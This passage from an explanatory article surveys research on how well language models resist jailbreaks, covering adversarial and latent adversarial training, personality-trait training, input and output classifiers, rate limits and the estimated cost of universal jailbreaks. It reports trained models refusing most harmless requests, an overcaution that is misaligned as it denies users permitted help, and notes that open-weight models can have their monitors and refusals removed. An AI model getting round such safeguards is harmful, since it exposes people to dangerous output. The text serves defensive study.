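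Attackers also benefit from computing power, and their success rose smoothly as they used more. For a model of fixed size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training increased the computation attackers needed to keep a 2% success rate, but didn't double it. If each doubling increased the attackers' requirement by 40%, for example, a thousandfold increase in training, or about ten doublings, would increase it only 29-fold. Larger models took more computation to attack at a given level of training, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing, although this is a long extrapolation from a few attacks on fairly small models.

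In the newest comparisons, a model's size alone is a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* covers seven models and finds that attacks tended to succeed less often against larger ones (rank correlation −0.64), though with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62% of the time against Mistral 7B but 18% against Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable model in each of three families was a mid-sized one, with 9 to 14 billion weights.

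General ability is also a poor predictor of resistance to attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes most of the difference between systems to how much work developers put into their defenses.

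### Training character instead of refusals

Adversarial training on prompts has to deal with an enormous number of possible attacks. Latent adversarial training avoids listing them by changing the model's activations directly. It searches for the change, within a size limit, that is most effective at producing a bad answer, then adjusts the weights so that the model answers well despite it. Because prompts affect the later layers only through activations, a model that withstood every change within the limit would also withstand every prompt whose effect stayed within it. Training can't guarantee protection against all jailbreaks, because the search may miss the most harmful change and a jailbreak may move the activations beyond the limit.

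*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to character. The training data consisted only of 66 statements about personality, with no harmful requests. The model had to agree with statements describing traits such as conscientiousness and disagree with ones describing traits such as malice, while the disturbance pushed it toward the opposite answer.

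After training, the success rates of five kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3 8B fell from between 12% and 27% to between 0% and 6%. On six sets of harmful requests not used in training, its average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. Llama 2 improved much less, and the most effective attack against it still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 40%. The trained Llama 3 model also refused 97% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, so some of its apparent robustness may come from refusing anything suspicious.

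In a follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) brought the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B close to zero, with little change in the model's scores on knowledge and mathematics. The model refused 66% of the harmless requests after this training, up from 53% before it. The standard version of latent adversarial training used 75 times as many examples and raised refusals to 99%.

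These results fit the idea that good traits are linked, so that strengthening a few protects many behaviors. However, Merzouk and colleagues found that training on irrelevant traits, or even on reversed answers, could also lower attack success if it went on long enough. Those models lost much of their general ability, and a model too damaged to give useful instructions will look safe on a jailbreak test. A low attack success rate alone is therefore weak evidence of good character. The choice of traits evidently still matters, because among versions with equally low attack success, the one trained to reject bad traits kept considerably more ability than the others.

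Both studies used models with only 7 or 8 billion weights. Some of the attacks in the follow-up adapted to the trained model, but none targeted the personality training itself. An attacker who knew about the method might do better.

### Safeguards outside the model

Companies also add safeguards that don't change the model's weights. An input classifier is a separate model that checks a prompt before the chatbot answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets a harmful answer from the chatbot, and an output classifier misses 1% of harmful answers. If the chatbot and the classifier fail independently, one attempt in a million succeeds, and the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds falls from about 63% to about 1%.

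As with redundant constraints, the classifier helps to the extent that it fails independently of the chatbot. If the same unusual wording confuses both, the classifier adds much less protection. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a stronger chatbot can be easier to attack if it understands text that a weaker monitor can't.

Companies can also limit the number of attempts. If a company bans an account after 100 suspicious prompts, an attacker with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt has about a 1% chance of success before losing the account. This makes the system safer without making the model more likely to refuse.

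The best-defended systems have become much harder to break. The institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological weapons, the earlier system took 10 minutes to break and the later one took over 7 hours. Still, the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It links the progress to several changes, including better safety training, faster repair of known weaknesses and real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Some of these defenses are outside the model, so the increase in time doesn't show how much more robust the model's own trained behavior became.

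*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading systems. All four accept an astronomical number of prompts, yet the estimates differed by a factor of more than 200. The researchers ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against the systems and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one would cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their tools would have to spend more than $14,000. A skilled attacker might spend less, since for some models expert help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

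Testing the model with its outside safeguards switched off would show how much of this protection comes from its disposition. The UK AI Security Institute found that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can disable these outside monitors and, with few resources, remove the trained refusals too. It also found that developers can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded.
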